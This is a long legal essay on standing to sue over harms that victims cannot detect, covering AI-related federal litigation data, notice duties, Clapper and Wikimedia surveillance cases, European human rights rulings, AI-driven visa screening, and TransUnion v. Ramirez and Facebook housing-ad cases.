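A class action needs only one victim to notice the harm, but having many victims doesn't help much if the same thing keeps them all from finding out. If each of *n* victims independently has a chance *q* of finding out, the chance that at least one does is 1 − (1 − *q*)<sup>*n*</sup>. For five thousand wrongly rejected farmers with a one-in-a-thousand chance each, that is more than 99%. But the farmers' chances are not independent if the agency sends them all the same letter and the letter doesn't mention software. A leak or a newspaper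 story would inform all of them at once, and without one probably nobody learns anything. So the view is strongest where a single company or agency holds all the evidence.

Metcalf, Moss and colleagues (2022), in *A relationship and not a thing*, explain why a company might prefer not to collect that evidence. The law can hold a company liable for ignoring dangers it knew about or could have foreseen, so studying a product's effects creates a legal risk. They also describe how German journalists tested software that scored videos of job interviews for traits such as conscientiousness, and found that adding a bookcase to the background changed a candidate's scores. A candidate rejected by such software might not know that it had scored her. If she found out, she would have to show that it was flawed, which takes expertise and access to the model and its training data.

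Even people who know that a company has their data may learn of the harm too late. Citron and Solove (2022), in *Privacy Harms*, give the example of a company that improperly passes personal data to a second company, which does nothing harmful with it until the deadline for suing has passed. They also criticise a 2018 appeals court ruling in a case where an employer had not told job applicants of their legal rights. The court held that this omission did not injure the applicants, because they had learned of those rights in time to sue. Citron and Solove call this a "closed circle", since people who don't know their rights will probably never sue, and anyone who does sue has shown that they knew them.

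### Which AI disputes reach federal court

If these arguments are right, court records will give a distorted picture of the harm AI does. *Visible to the Court*, by Yu and Hutson (2026) with two colleagues at the University of Washington, tries to measure the distortion. The team searched GovInfo, the federal government's public archive, for court opinions that mentioned artificial intelligence in the first ten pages. The search, last run in April 2026, found 727 opinions. One team member read them all and removed 168 in which AI was not central to the dispute. The remaining 559 run from 2006 to 2026, and the number has more than doubled since 2023.

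The team sorted the opinions by topic, starting from a list of AI policy problems that the law professor Ryan Calo published in 2017. They revised the list over five rounds, reading ten randomly chosen opinions each time. GPT-5, an OpenAI language model, then labelled the rest, and two people checked a random 50 by hand. The agreement score for topics was 0.86, where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect. It was 0.94 for the kinds of litigant and technology, and 0.84, on a separate sample of 70, for whether each side owned the AI, used it or was subject to it. These scores are high, but a random 50 would contain only about two of the 22 opinions on discrimination, so the check is weak evidence that the model labelled the rarer topics correctly.

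| Topic | Opinions | Share of 559 | Typical dispute |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI in legal proceedings | 217 | 38.8% | A party files papers that a chatbot wrote |
| Intellectual property | 135 | 24.2% | A company trains a model on copyrighted books |
| Consumer protection | 86 | 15.4% | A seller exaggerates what its AI can do |
| Data protection | 43 | 7.7% | An app stores face scans without consent |
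| Harmful conduct | 38 | 6.8% | Negligence or distress involving an AI system |
| Justice and equity | 22 | 3.9% | Hiring software disadvantages older applicants |
| Anti-competition | 18 | 3.2% | A firm uses AI to keep out rivals |

Most opinions in the largest group concern the use of AI in the lawsuit itself, so Yu and Hutson left that group out when they counted who sues whom. In the other 342 opinions, the plaintiffs were individuals in 150, corporations in 138, investors in 23 and government bodies in 21. The defendants were corporations in 265, individuals in 43 and government bodies in 24.

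Ordinary people therefore do reach federal court over AI, slightly more often than companies. They most often rely on consumer protection law (45% of their cases) and data protection law (28%), and some cases involve both. Only 37 of the 150 are class actions. Companies mostly sue over things they own, and 59% of their cases involve intellectual property.

Calo's list also included "safety and certification", but the team found no litigation on it and dropped the category. The lack of cases doesn't prove that there are many hidden safety failures. As Yu and Hutson point out, courts are in no position to create a general safety certificate for AI, and nobody can sue to enforce a requirement that doesn't exist.

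### What the gap between incidents and cases proves

Yu and Hutson then compared the opinions with the AI Incident Database, a public catalogue of harms and near misses drawn largely from news reports. Their March 2026 copy held roughly 990 incidents. Failures and limitations of AI systems made up 26% of these, and disinformation, surveillance and influence at scale another 8.5%. Neither group had a clear counterpart among the court topics. Discrimination and unequal performance accounted for 15% of incidents but 3.9% of opinions, or 6.4% when opinions on AI in legal proceedings are excluded. Intellectual property was more common in the opinions than in the database, where the closest matching category had two incidents.

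They conclude that outcomes in federal court depend less on where AI causes harm than on which harms existing law recognises. The privacy cases support this. Data protection makes up 12.6% of the 342 opinions, while privacy and security make up 7.7% of incidents. Many of these suits rely on an Illinois statute that lets people claim fixed damages when a company collects their biometric data, such as fingerprints and face scans, without consent. The statute may therefore explain the number of privacy cases better than the amount of harm does. People who allege discrimination, by contrast, often have to prove that somebody intended it, which is very hard when the decision came from opaque software.

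The comparison is much weaker evidence about harms that nobody notices. An incident can enter the database only if somebody notices it, so the farmer is missing from both lists. The gap between the lists consists of harms that people noticed but didn't litigate, or litigated somewhere the search didn't cover. A better test would start from harms uncovered by an audit or a leak and count how many of the victims had already sued.

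The two lists also count different things. An incident may have hurt thousands of people or nobody, one lawsuit can produce several opinions, and the database is not limited to the United States. A single person matched the two sets of categories, which divide the subject differently. If faulty software caused a crash, the database might record a system failure while a court heard a negligence claim. *Beyond the Legal Lens* (2025) raises a similar difficulty about privacy, arguing that the standard lists of privacy harms, including one by Citron and Solove, come from American case law, while people experience those harms very differently.

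The study's archive also omits state court opinions, suits that settled without a written opinion, disputes that went to private arbitration, and claims that nobody filed. The keyword search would miss an opinion that used "algorithm" or "automated decision system" instead of the search terms, so a suit over the farm-loan software might not appear. Yu and Hutson report that standing and arbitration often ended cases before a judge considered the alleged harm, but they did not count those cases.

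### A duty to tell people

If victims don't sue because they don't know, an obvious remedy is a legal duty for whoever used the system to tell them. Citron and Solove argue that a person who learns that her data affected a decision can correct the data, explain it or raise something that outweighs it. Without notice, she loses that chance even if the decision would have been the same, much as a person denied a day in court loses something even if she would have lost the case. Notice also costs the agency little, because it already knows that it used the software, whereas the farmer might never find out however much he spent. An organisation that has to explain its decisions also has to keep records of how it made them, so it gains less from staying ignorant.

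A duty to notify helps much less if the affected person cannot enforce it. *Between Niti and Nyaya* (Gaikwad, Aragula and colleagues, 2026) studies 49 AI governance documents from 19 American states, with North Carolina as the main case. It distinguishes a duty that an agency owes to its superiors from a right that a person can invoke. North Carolina's framework for responsible AI use directs state agencies to notify people whom AI may affect, but it gives those people no enforceable right.

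The federal government has required its agencies to list their uses of AI since December 2020. A 2024 memorandum added requirements for notice, the right to opt out, human review and appeal. Its replacement in April 2025 kept the lists, human oversight and appeals but dropped notice and the opt-out. The farmer might therefore be able to appeal a decision without ever learning that AI had influenced it.

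Even a right to notice has limits. The farmer may learn from a letter that software ranked his application, but he would need the reasons for his ranking and the system's error rates to judge whether it ranked him wrongly. People would also stop reading notices if they received too many. Citron and Solove observe that hardly anyone reads privacy policies, and that reading them would be irrational given how many organisations collect data. People are more likely to read a notice that arrives with a refusal, because they already have a reason to.

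### Looking for harm without a complaint

Other proposals rely on people who go looking for violations, as American housing law already does. A landlord who discriminates may tell a Black applicant that the flat is taken, and she has no reason to doubt it. Testers pose as renters to find out whether landlords give everyone the same answer. Schwartz's *Privacy Standing* notes that the Supreme Court has let testers sue over false information about available housing even if they never intended to rent. This is a good counterexample to the claim that courts cannot address harms that victims don't notice. But it depends on a statute that gives everyone a right to truthful information, and on a practice that outsiders can test. Testing would be harder if, for example, the tester had to pose as a farmer with ten years of accounts.

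Citron and Solove would encourage private investigation of violations by requiring proof of harm only from plaintiffs who want compensation. If a suit aims to deter violations, they think the judge should base the award on what would deter them, even if the plaintiff lost nothing. This would help with undetected harm because a violation is often easier to find than its effects. They defend Melody Stoops, who bought 35 mobile phones to catch companies making illegal marketing calls. A federal judge dismissed her suit because she had wanted the calls, but they think she was doing the enforcement work that Congress meant to reward. They admit that lawyers in privacy class actions often do better than their clients, and that paying a few cents each to a billion people could bankrupt a company.

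Public enforcers can act without an injured plaintiff. The Federal Trade Commission, the main federal consumer protection agency, can treat a practice as unfair if it does "a small harm to a large number of people", which is almost a definition of dispersed harm. But regulators have limited staff and money. Citron and Solove cite a year in which people made 47,704 complaints under the federal law on marketing calls and the agency responsible issued 23 citations. An agency that cannot keep up with the complaints it receives is unlikely to spend much time looking for harms nobody has reported.

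Audits can find such harms, but Metcalf and colleagues warn that even audits that made headlines changed products only when companies chose to act. They prefer impact assessments modelled on environmental law. A developer would have to study its system's likely effects and submit the results to a regulator. The public could read the results and sue the regulator for accepting a poor assessment. Metcalf and colleagues expect regulators to drift towards the industry's priorities unless outsiders can challenge them.

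The environmental model does not avoid the problem of standing, however, as the conservationists in *Lujan* found. Someone who wanted to challenge an assessment of the farm-loan software would probably still need an injury of her own, though she might at least learn of it from the published assessment.

### Whether this is a job for legislatures

Someone who shares Scalia's view could accept most of these proposals but argue that legislatures should enact them. A legislature or regulator could require every lender in the country to notify the customers its software turns away, but no judge could. People who hold the third view largely agree, because their complaint is about what courts cannot do alone.

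Their reply is that Congress has already passed such laws and the Supreme Court has made them harder to enforce. The Fair Credit Reporting Act of 1970 requires credit bureaus to tell people what their files contain and what rights they have. Yet, as Schwartz explains, the Court wrote in *Spokeo* that a person who did not receive a required notice has no concrete injury if the information about her was accurate. In *TransUnion* it rejected the class's complaints about how the bureau had sent the required information, calling them complaints about "formatting errors". Citron and Solove add that the Act gave people a federal right to sue credit bureaus in exchange for restricting their right to sue under state law for defamation and invasion of privacy, so these rulings leave some people unable to bring either kind of claim.

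The rulings restrict only private suits in federal court, so Congress can still have an agency enforce the law, and a state can let its residents sue in its own courts. Not all federal suits over missing notices fail. Citron and Solove describe a 2018 appeals ruling, before *TransUnion*, that let a job applicant sue because the employer had withheld a background report she could have responded to. If a legislature wants people to be able to enforce a duty to notify in federal court, it would do well to require the notice while the decision can still change.

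## Secret surveillance and the need to prove one was watched

An intelligence agency that tells people it reads their email loses most of the benefit of reading it, whereas an agency that tells a farmer it used software on his application loses little. Governments therefore keep surveillance secret, and people who suspect they are being watched cannot expect a notice that would help them sue. In the United States, people who challenge a surveillance programme without proof that it reached them usually fail, but the European Court of Human Rights will hear them under certain conditions.

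### Five links in *Clapper*

The leading American case concerns the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act of 1978, which regulates electronic spying for foreign intelligence. Originally the government had to convince the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Court that each target was probably a foreign power or its agent. In 2008 Congress added Section 702, which dropped that requirement for foreigners abroad. The court now reviews general procedures for choosing targets and handling what the government collects, and the government need not describe each target. Officials may not target Americans under Section 702, but they can collect an American's messages to a targeted foreigner.

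A group of lawyers, journalists and human rights, labour and media organisations sued on the day the 2008 law took effect. One of them, the lawyer Scott McKay, had represented a man whom a jury acquitted of terrorism charges and a detainee at Guantánamo Bay, and he regularly phoned and emailed relatives, investigators and experts abroad. Another, the researcher Joanne Mariner, tried to find people whom the CIA had sent to countries that tortured them. Nobody disputed that intercepting such conversations would be a concrete injury. But in the U.S. Supreme Court's *Clapper v. Amnesty International USA* (2013), Justice Samuel Alito wrote for a majority of five that the plaintiffs had not shown it would happen to them. He thought their fear depended on five uncertain events:

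1. The government would have to target the plaintiffs' foreign contacts. The plaintiffs did not know whom it targeted, and several had sworn only that they had to "assume" somebody was listening.
2. It would have to use Section 702 and not one of its other powers, such as the older parts of the same statute or help from a foreign intelligence service.
3. The special court would have to approve the government's procedures.
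4. The interception would have to work.
5. The plaintiffs would have to be taking part in the particular conversations that the government intercepted.

Alito held that a threatened injury must be "certainly impending", and that the appeals court was wrong to accept an "objectively reasonable likelihood". The second link also defeated the plaintiffs because even one who proved that the government was about to read her email would have to prove that it was using Section 702. Otherwise, she could not trace her injury to the law she was challenging.

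In a footnote, Alito conceded that the Court had not always demanded literal certainty. Some earlier plaintiffs had only needed to show a "substantial risk" of harm, which might lead a reasonable person to spend money to avoid it. He did not decide whether that standard differs from the one he applied, because he thought these plaintiffs failed under either.

The plaintiffs also argued that the risk of surveillance was already harming them, because it led them to avoid some calls, speak in generalities and travel to meet people face to face. Alito replied that people cannot "manufacture standing" by spending money to avoid a harm that is not certainly impending. Otherwise anyone could qualify for a lower standard by buying a plane ticket. He added that McKay had reason to be careful before 2008, because the government had monitored one of his clients under the older rules.

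### The chance that at least one call is intercepted

Justice Breyer, writing for the four dissenters, thought the interception the plaintiffs feared was about as likely as most future events that common sense predicts. The plaintiffs talked about terrorism suspects with people close to those suspects, so the government had a strong motive to listen. It also had the means, and had already intercepted some 10,000 calls and 20,000 emails involving one of McKay's clients. The special court was unlikely to object, since the government had made 1,676 applications to it in 2011, withdrawn two and won approval for the rest. Breyer argued that anyone disputing such a strong inference should have to show why it fails, just as someone who claims that a special chemical will keep the streets dry in pouring rain should have to show that.

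He also listed earlier cases in which plaintiffs had sued over less certain harms. In one, the Court let landlords challenge a limit on rent increases before they had shown that they would raise any rent enough to trigger it. In another, it let alfalfa farmers sue because bees might carry pollen from genetically engineered crops into their fields, and it counted the cost of testing for contamination as an injury. Alito distinguished the farmers' case by pointing to their evidence, including where growers were planting the new seed and how far bees fly. The blog emptywheel, which covers national security law, concluded that Alito seemed to value the standing of property owners above that of people with less tangible rights.

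Part of the disagreement is about whether to estimate the chance that the government intercepts a particular conversation or the chance that it intercepts any of them. For a single conversation the harm looks remote, since five links that each had a 70% chance of holding would all hold only about 17% of the time. But a plaintiff needs only one interception, and small chances add up over many conversations, as with the farmers' chances of finding out about the software. At an independent 1% chance per call, the government would almost certainly intercept at least one of 500 calls. The real chance would be lower, because an agency that ignores a contact ignores all of that contact's calls. Still, a plaintiff with many contacts in places the government watches closely is much more likely to be overheard than the chance for a single conversation suggests.

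More calls do not help prove the second link, because the government might have intercepted all of them under some other power. Breyer answered that Section 702 let the government listen to people it could not have targeted under the old statute, such as a detainee's relatives, who are not agents of any foreign power. The government would therefore be likely to use Section 702 for at least some of the calls. But this does not rule out methods that operate outside the statute altogether, and on that point the majority had the stronger argument.

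Later plaintiffs have faced the same difficulty. *Standing and Probabilistic Injury* gives the example of a journalist who said he had narrowly escaped five American bombings. A federal appeals court held in 2021 that he could not sue, because he could not show that the government had targeted him.

### The other ways to get a ruling

Alito denied that his ruling put Section 702 beyond judicial review. He wrote that the special court examines the government's procedures and that a phone or internet company can challenge an order to help with surveillance. If the government wants to use what it collected as evidence against someone in court, it must tell that person, who can then contest the surveillance.

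This last route depends on the government giving notice, which it did not always do. In 2013 the Solicitor General, who represents the government before the Supreme Court, confessed error on the subject. In a later surveillance case, the government's lawyer acknowledged a "dispute" about past notices and said that officials had "redoubled" their efforts since 2013. Companies do have standing, but they have less reason to object than the customers whose messages they hand over. The special court normally hears only from the government.

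During the argument in *Clapper*, someone suggested the simpler solution of having the government tell a judge privately whether it was intercepting the plaintiffs' messages. Alito rejected this, writing that the plaintiffs had to prove their own standing and that a terrorist could find out whether he was under surveillance by filing a suit and seeing whether the judge dismissed it. The second objection is a serious problem for any procedure in which the ruling on standing reveals whether someone is being watched, though Britain has found a partial way around it.

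### How Wikimedia proved enough and still lost

A little over three months after *Clapper*, newspapers began publishing documents that Edward Snowden had taken from the National Security Agency (NSA), the main American agency for electronic spying. The government then declassified some details of its programmes. In 2015 the Wikimedia Foundation, which runs Wikipedia, and eight other organisations sued over one programme, Upstream. In it, telecommunications companies help the NSA search messages crossing the internet's main cables for its targets' email addresses, phone numbers and similar identifiers.

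A federal judge in Maryland, T. S. Ellis, dismissed the suit in October 2015, as a timeline by Georgetown's Free Speech Project shows. In May 2017 the Fourth Circuit, the federal appeals court for Maryland and nearby states, revived Wikimedia's part of it. Wikimedia had made three claims, which its judges thought were together enough to make it plausible that the NSA was copying its messages:

- Wikimedia's messages travel over every cable that carries internet traffic into and out of the United States.
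- The NSA monitors at least one of those cables.
- The NSA has to copy all the text traffic on a cable in order to find the messages it wants.

This argument did not require guessing whom the NSA was looking for, because the target did not matter if the agency copied everything on the way. The other eight organisations could not say that their messages crossed every cable. They argued that the NSA must be copying nearly all international traffic to meet its goals, but the appeals judges found too little factual support for that. The only plaintiff that could show it was probably affected was one of the world's largest websites, and an ordinary person whose email crosses one or two cables would have had more trouble.

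Wikimedia now had to produce evidence. The government's internet expert, Henning Schulzrinne, who had no inside knowledge of Upstream, testified that the NSA could in theory filter the traffic before copying it and so avoid Wikimedia's messages. Wikimedia's expert, Scott Bradner, replied that such filtering would mean the NSA was deliberately ignoring most of the internet, and that it did not fit what the government had disclosed. Ellis ruled for the government in December 2019.

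On appeal in *Wikimedia Foundation v. National Security Agency* (2021), the Fourth Circuit again found enough evidence of standing, mainly in a declassified 2011 opinion of the surveillance court. That opinion recorded the government's concession that the NSA would acquire certain messages passing through an "international Internet link" it was monitoring. The government argued that the meaning of this phrase was classified. Judge Albert Diaz answered that it might conceivably be code for anything from "a chihuahua to a chandelier", but that it was sensible to read it as a cable into or out of the country. Wikimedia had shown standing using only public evidence, which the *Clapper* plaintiffs could not do, but it lost the case because the government had invoked the state secrets privilege.

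### The state secrets privilege

The state secrets privilege lets the government keep evidence out of a lawsuit if disclosing it would endanger national security. Its modern form comes from *United States v. Reynolds* (1953). Three civilians had died when an Air Force bomber crashed while testing secret electronic equipment, and their widows asked for the accident report. The Supreme Court, without reading the report, allowed the Air Force to withhold it. The report, later declassified, described poor maintenance and contained no details of the secret equipment. In 2005 a federal appeals court refused to reopen the case, accepting that even routine information about the bomber might have been sensitive in the early 1950s.

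A judge handles a claim of privilege in three steps. She first checks that the head of the responsible department has personally considered the matter and formally claimed the privilege. In Wikimedia's case, the Director of National Intelligence, Daniel Coats, claimed it over seven categories of information, including where Upstream operates and whose messages it collects. The judge then asks whether there is a reasonable danger that disclosure would harm national security. She looks harder at the claim if the plaintiff badly needs the evidence, but once she is satisfied that the information is a state secret, no amount of need can outweigh the privilege.

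The last step is to decide whether the case can continue without the secret evidence. Judges in the Fourth Circuit dismiss a case if the plaintiff cannot prove her claim without it, if the defendant cannot properly answer the claim without it, or if continuing would create an unjustifiable risk of disclosure. Diaz held that the government could not answer Wikimedia's claim without revealing how and where Upstream works. He thought a trial that heard only Wikimedia's side would be unfair. Judge Diana Motz agreed with him about standing but not about dismissal. She thought a judge could examine the government's possible defences in private, and that the court should at least wait, because the Supreme Court had just agreed to decide a closely related question.

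The question was whether the 1978 surveillance statute displaces the privilege. One section tells judges to review surveillance records privately and decide whether the surveillance was lawful. Wikimedia read it as covering suits like its own, while Diaz thought it applied only when the government tries to use the surveillance as evidence. In March 2022 the Supreme Court unanimously held in *FBI v. Fazaga* that the section does not displace the privilege. In February 2023 it declined to hear Wikimedia's appeal, which ended the case.

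Together, the two rules make it hard to challenge secret surveillance. A plaintiff needs evidence of a secret programme to establish standing, and if she finds some, the government can argue that it cannot respond without revealing more. Diaz wrote that the government does not always invoke the privilege, and gave the example of a challenge by the American Civil Liberties Union (ACLU) to the NSA's collection of domestic phone records. In 2015 another appeals court held that collection unlawful. But the ACLU had a kind of evidence that few plaintiffs will have. A leaked order, which the government had confirmed was genuine, directed the ACLU's phone company to hand over the records of every call, so the ACLU could show that its own records were included.

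### Strasbourg's different starting point

The European Court of Human Rights enforces the European Convention on Human Rights, which requires applicants to claim to be victims of a violation. In secret surveillance cases, the court long alternated between two approaches. Sometimes it let a person complain about a law that threatened everyone who used a phone, and sometimes it required a "reasonable likelihood" that the authorities had listened to the applicant, much as the American appeals court did in *Clapper*. The court settled the matter in *Roman Zakharov v. Russia* (2015).

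Zakharov ran a publishing company and the St Petersburg branch of a group that defended press freedom. He complained that Russian rules forced mobile phone companies to install equipment that let the security service listen to any call. Russian courts dismissed his claim because he could not prove that anyone had intercepted his calls. The European Court of Human Rights decided unanimously that he did not need that proof, and that Russia had violated his right to private life.

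They laid down two conditions. First, the applicant must belong to a group that the law targets, or the law must affect all users of a communication service because it allows the authorities to intercept anyone. The second condition depends on the remedies in the applicant's own country. If people there have no effective way to challenge secret surveillance, the public has good reason to suspect abuse, and the threat of surveillance itself restricts their freedom to communicate, so an applicant need not show any particular risk to herself. If effective remedies exist, she must show that something about her situation puts her at risk.

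Under the second condition, the lack of any other remedy makes it easier to bring a complaint in Strasbourg, whereas Alito held that the lack of any other plaintiff is no reason to find standing. This is because the courts see their roles differently. Alito was worried that judges would intrude on the President's and Congress's decisions, particularly about intelligence, while the Strasbourg judges were worried that nobody would check whether a government was keeping to the Convention.

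European judges can apply this rule partly because they review the law itself. They could determine from published texts whether Russian law required a judge's approval and whether officials could bypass it, without learning whose calls the security service had recorded. American judges could have examined the text of Section 702 in the same way, so secrecy alone does not explain the result in *Clapper*. A Strasbourg victory can have limited practical effect. Russia kept its interception system and ceased to be a party to the Convention in 2022.

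In *Big Brother Watch v. United Kingdom* (2021), the judges applied this kind of review to bulk interception, in which an agency collects huge numbers of messages and then searches them. They held that bulk interception does not in itself violate the Convention but needs "end-to-end safeguards". An independent body must approve the operation at the start, officials must assess at each stage whether their actions are necessary and proportionate, and independent review must be available afterwards. The judges found that Britain had fallen short, partly because a government minister, not an independent body, had approved the warrants. They thought the intrusion grows as the agency moves from collecting messages to searching them and then to examining what a particular person wrote, so the safeguards must be strongest at the end.

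The judgment was a mixed result for opponents of bulk interception. The judges confirmed that they can get a hearing, but also set out how governments can carry on lawfully, and one dissenting judge thought the judgment had opened the way to an electronic "Big Brother" in Europe. The ruling on remedies was more helpful to opponents. The judges held that a remedy need not depend on telling people that an agency has intercepted their messages, and that one open to anyone who suspects interception may even protect people better.

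Britain already had such a remedy. Its Investigatory Powers Tribunal can look at secret files for anyone who believes that an agency has watched her. If it upholds the complaint, it tells her. Otherwise it says only that it has made no determination in her favour, which could mean that she wasn't watched or that she was watched lawfully. This largely answers Alito's point about the terrorist, because he would learn something only if the surveillance had been unlawful. In 2015 the tribunal told Amnesty International, whose American branch had lost in *Clapper*, that the British eavesdropping agency had kept some of Amnesty's messages longer than the rules allowed.

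### What AI adds

All these cases assume that collecting messages is the main step, and that analysts then read some of them. In March 2026 two civil liberties groups, the ACLU and the Center for Democracy and Technology (CDT), argued that AI has changed the second step. Their amicus brief in *Anthropic PBC v. U.S. Department of War* (2026) supported Anthropic, an AI company that had refused to let the military use its models for mass surveillance of Americans. Before AI, agencies held far more data than people could read, which gave the public some practical protection. According to the brief, software can combine location records, browsing histories and social media posts into a detailed account of a person's life, and can do this for everyone in a dataset.

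Much of the data comes from commercial brokers, who compile it from phone apps, websites and public records. The Defense Intelligence Agency has acknowledged buying location data from American smartphones and searching it with only internal approval. The files may identify a phone by a number instead of its owner's name, but a few locations are usually enough to identify the owner, and AI can do this quickly for thousands of phones. According to the brief, the main federal statute on stored messages, passed in 1986, restricts what the government can demand from communications companies but does not cover purchases from brokers. In 2018 the Supreme Court held that police need a warrant to obtain a week of a person's location records from a phone company, but the agency considers that decision too narrow to apply to data it buys.

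The brief is advocacy, and part of it describes what AI could do, because the public knows little about how agencies use it now. Its examples of current use are narrower. Border officials analyse drivers' travel patterns to pick out "suspicious" vehicles, for instance, and immigration officials use AI to find people to investigate.

AI and bulk data purchases would make standing easier to prove in some ways and harder in others. Some of the links in *Clapper* become much easier to prove, because a broker's dataset may contain nearly every phone in a city and an agency need not choose a target before buying it. Breyer's argument from the government's capacity also becomes stronger. But if nearly everyone is in the dataset, the serious injury is what the software infers about a person, and she will know even less about that than about whether someone recorded her calls. The government could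 also cite *TransUnion*, in which people whose false credit files never left the company had no standing. The best reply may be that the Fourth Circuit treated the copying and review of Wikimedia's messages as an injury in itself, without asking what the NSA did with them. Whether courts would treat purchased data the same way is an open question.

### Screening the posts of visa holders

Foreigners in the United States have had more success in court when challenging monitoring that officials discuss openly. In March 2025 the news site Axios reported that the State Department would use AI to search students' social media and revoke the visas of those who appeared to support Hamas. Immigration officers then arrested several students and academics who had joined pro-Palestinian protests or written in their support. The American Association of University Professors and the Middle East Studies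 Association sued in Boston over the arrests and deportations.

The government could have argued, as it had in *Clapper*, that the associations' members were merely afraid. The Supreme Court held in *Laird v. Tatum* (1972) that people cannot sue merely because knowing about an Army intelligence programme discourages them from speaking. But Judge William Young let the Boston case go to trial, where noncitizen professors described what they had stopped writing and doing. A homeland security official testified that his staff had compiled reports on protesters from a list of about 5,000 names, most of them from a website that publishes profiles of critics of Israel. In September 2025 Young ruled that the policy violated the First Amendment. The professors' fear was easier to accept as an injury than the fear in *Laird* because the government had arrested people in their position.

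A suit that three unions filed in New York in October 2025 tests AI monitoring more directly, because it challenges the screening itself. The United Auto Workers, the Communications Workers of America and the American Federation of Teachers alleged that the government uses AI and other automated tools to search the posts of visa holders and permanent residents for views it dislikes. They said that members had deleted posts or stopped posting, and that this had made organising harder. On a strict reading of *Clapper*, the members inflicted those harms on themselves. But the unions do not have to guess whom the government is screening. In August 2025 the State Department said it was reviewing everyone with a valid American visa, more than 55 million people, and in October it announced that it had revoked six visas over posts about the killing of the activist Charlie Kirk.

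With those announcements, plaintiffs can rely on the defendant's public statements for most of what was guesswork in *Clapper*. The government made the announcements only because it wanted visa holders to know it was watching. A driver whom police stop because border software flagged her route as suspicious has nothing similar to show a judge, and if the officer says she was speeding, she will probably believe him.

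## Software decisions that the affected person never learns of

Sergio Ramirez learned from a car salesman that his credit file linked him to a terrorist list. In February 2011 he and his wife agreed on a price for a Nissan in Dublin, California, and the dealership ran a credit check. The salesman then refused to sell him the car, saying that he was on a "terrorist list". TransUnion, the credit bureau, had wrongly flagged him because it compared only first and last names with those on the government's list. Ramirez's wife bought the car instead, and he cancelled a trip to Mexico. When he asked TransUnion for his file, it sent him a copy without the alert. The next day it sent a separate letter saying that his name was a potential match.

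Ramirez sued on behalf of the 8,185 people who had received a similar letter in the first seven months of 2011. The jury awarded each of them about $7,300, or more than $60 million in total, and an appeals court reduced the total to about $40 million. In *TransUnion LLC v. Ramirez* (2021), five Supreme Court justices held that most of the 8,185 had no standing to collect anything.

### The letter in the desk drawer

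Before trial, the two sides agreed that TransUnion had sent potential creditors reports on 1,853 of these people during those seven months, and none on the other 6,332. Justice Kavanaugh, writing for the majority, compared the alert to defamation, which injures a person when somebody else reads the false statement. He concluded that the 1,853 had a concrete injury and the other 6,332 did not, because an alert that was never sent was like a defamatory letter kept in its writer's desk drawer.

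The 6,332 argued that they had lived with a risk because TransUnion could have sent out their reports at any moment. Kavanaugh replied that a serious and imminent risk can justify an order to prevent the harm, but does not by itself justify damages. In his example, a woman who drives home just ahead of a reckless driver and arrives safely has no claim, though she could sue if the driver hit her. He left open whether someone who knows about a risk could sue over the distress it causes. That did not help the 6,332, because nobody had shown that they knew about the alerts, and he wrote that many of them would first learn of their "injury" when they received a cheque for it.

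That remark concerns only risk, and it does not mean that people who don't know about a harm can never sue over it. The 1,853 did not have to prove that they knew about the reports, because a false report can damage a person's reputation without that person hearing of it. The farmer whose application sits at the bottom of the pile would also have a concrete injury if he lost the loan because of his ranking, since losing money is the clearest kind. If the agency reached his file in time and lent him the money anyway, he would be in much the same position as the 6,332.

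The class's best argument was that the agreement about whose reports had gone out covered only seven of the 46 months they were suing over. In those seven months TransUnion sent out reports on 23% of the class. If the chance was the same in every other seven-month period, about three-quarters of the 6,332 people whose reports had not gone out in those months would have had one go out in the remaining 39. The true figure was probably lower, because people tend to ask for their file when they are about to borrow, and everyone in the class had asked for theirs in those same seven months. Kavanaugh called the argument serious but said that the lawyers could have tried to contact the 6,332 and prove, person by person, that their reports had gone out.

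Justice Thomas, who usually reads standing narrowly, wrote the main dissent, and three liberal justices joined it. He distinguished duties owed to the whole community, such as the duty to consult about endangered species in *Lujan*, from duties owed to a particular person. Judges had long let people sue without proof of loss over a breach of a duty owed to them personally, and the first Congress gave copyright holders that kind of claim. A credit bureau owes accuracy to the person whose file it keeps. Thomas also noted that an earlier jury had punished TransUnion for matching a woman born in 1944 with one born in 1971, and that the bureau still did not compare birth dates. He predicted that state courts, which Article III does not bind, would now hear these cases.

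Justice Elena Kagan, in a separate dissent, asked why it was speculative that a company that sells credit reports would sell one. Unlike Thomas, she would still require a real harm or a real risk of one, but she would nearly always accept Congress's judgment that it exists. The dissenters have the stronger argument about the size of the risk. The majority's stronger point is that the award gave the same sum to a man who was refused a car sale and to people whose files the company may never have sent to anyone.

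### Housing advertisements that some people did not see

Unlike Ramirez, who could request a copy of the file containing his alert, people who miss an advertisement because software did not show it to them have nothing to request. Two federal appeals courts have considered whether such people can sue.

Rosemarie Vargas, a disabled Hispanic single mother in New York, looked for housing on Facebook in 2018 and 2019. Her searches for Manhattan produced no advertisements there. When she and a white friend sat side by side and ran the same search, the friend saw more advertisements, in places Vargas would have preferred. In *Vargas v. Facebook, Inc.* (2023), the Ninth Circuit, the appeals court for California and other western states, let her case go ahead by two votes to one. The trial judge had faulted her for not identifying the advertisements she hadn't seen, but the majority answered that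 her complaint was that they had been concealed from her. The majority also rejected Facebook's claim to the immunity that websites have for other people's content, because Facebook had created the categories, sorted users into them, and given advertisers menus for excluding people.

Neuhtah Opiotennione, who had been an original plaintiff in that suit too, was 55 and looking for an apartment near Washington. Several property companies had aimed Facebook advertisements at people aged 50 and under. In *Neuhtah Opiotennione v. Bozzuto Management Company* (2025), three Fourth Circuit judges agreed that she could not sue. Judge Allison Rushing wrote that millions of people had not seen the advertisements, including many in the targeted age group. Opiotennione had scrolled through her News Feed and waited, without asking the companies for anything, and the apartments were on their public websites.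 She had also given no reason to think she would have seen the advertisements without the age limit, because the companies targeted people by interests too, such as pets and luxury goods, and Facebook's software then chose among those who qualified.

The two rulings conflict less than their results suggest. Rushing distinguished *Vargas* in a footnote because Vargas had searched and a friend's identical search had shown what she was missing. Both courts also required the discrimination to have affected the plaintiff personally. They differ on how much a plaintiff must be able to say about what the software would otherwise have shown her, before she has seen any of the defendant's records. Only paid advertisements used the targeting tools, and Vargas did not say whether the ones her friend saw were paid. The Ninth Circuit majority inferred from the volume of paid advertising on Facebook that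 at least one probably was, and held that if she could not prove it later she would lose on the merits. The dissenting judge, John Owens, treated the gap as a failure to show injury, as Rushing did, and noted that Facebook labels paid advertisements "Sponsored".

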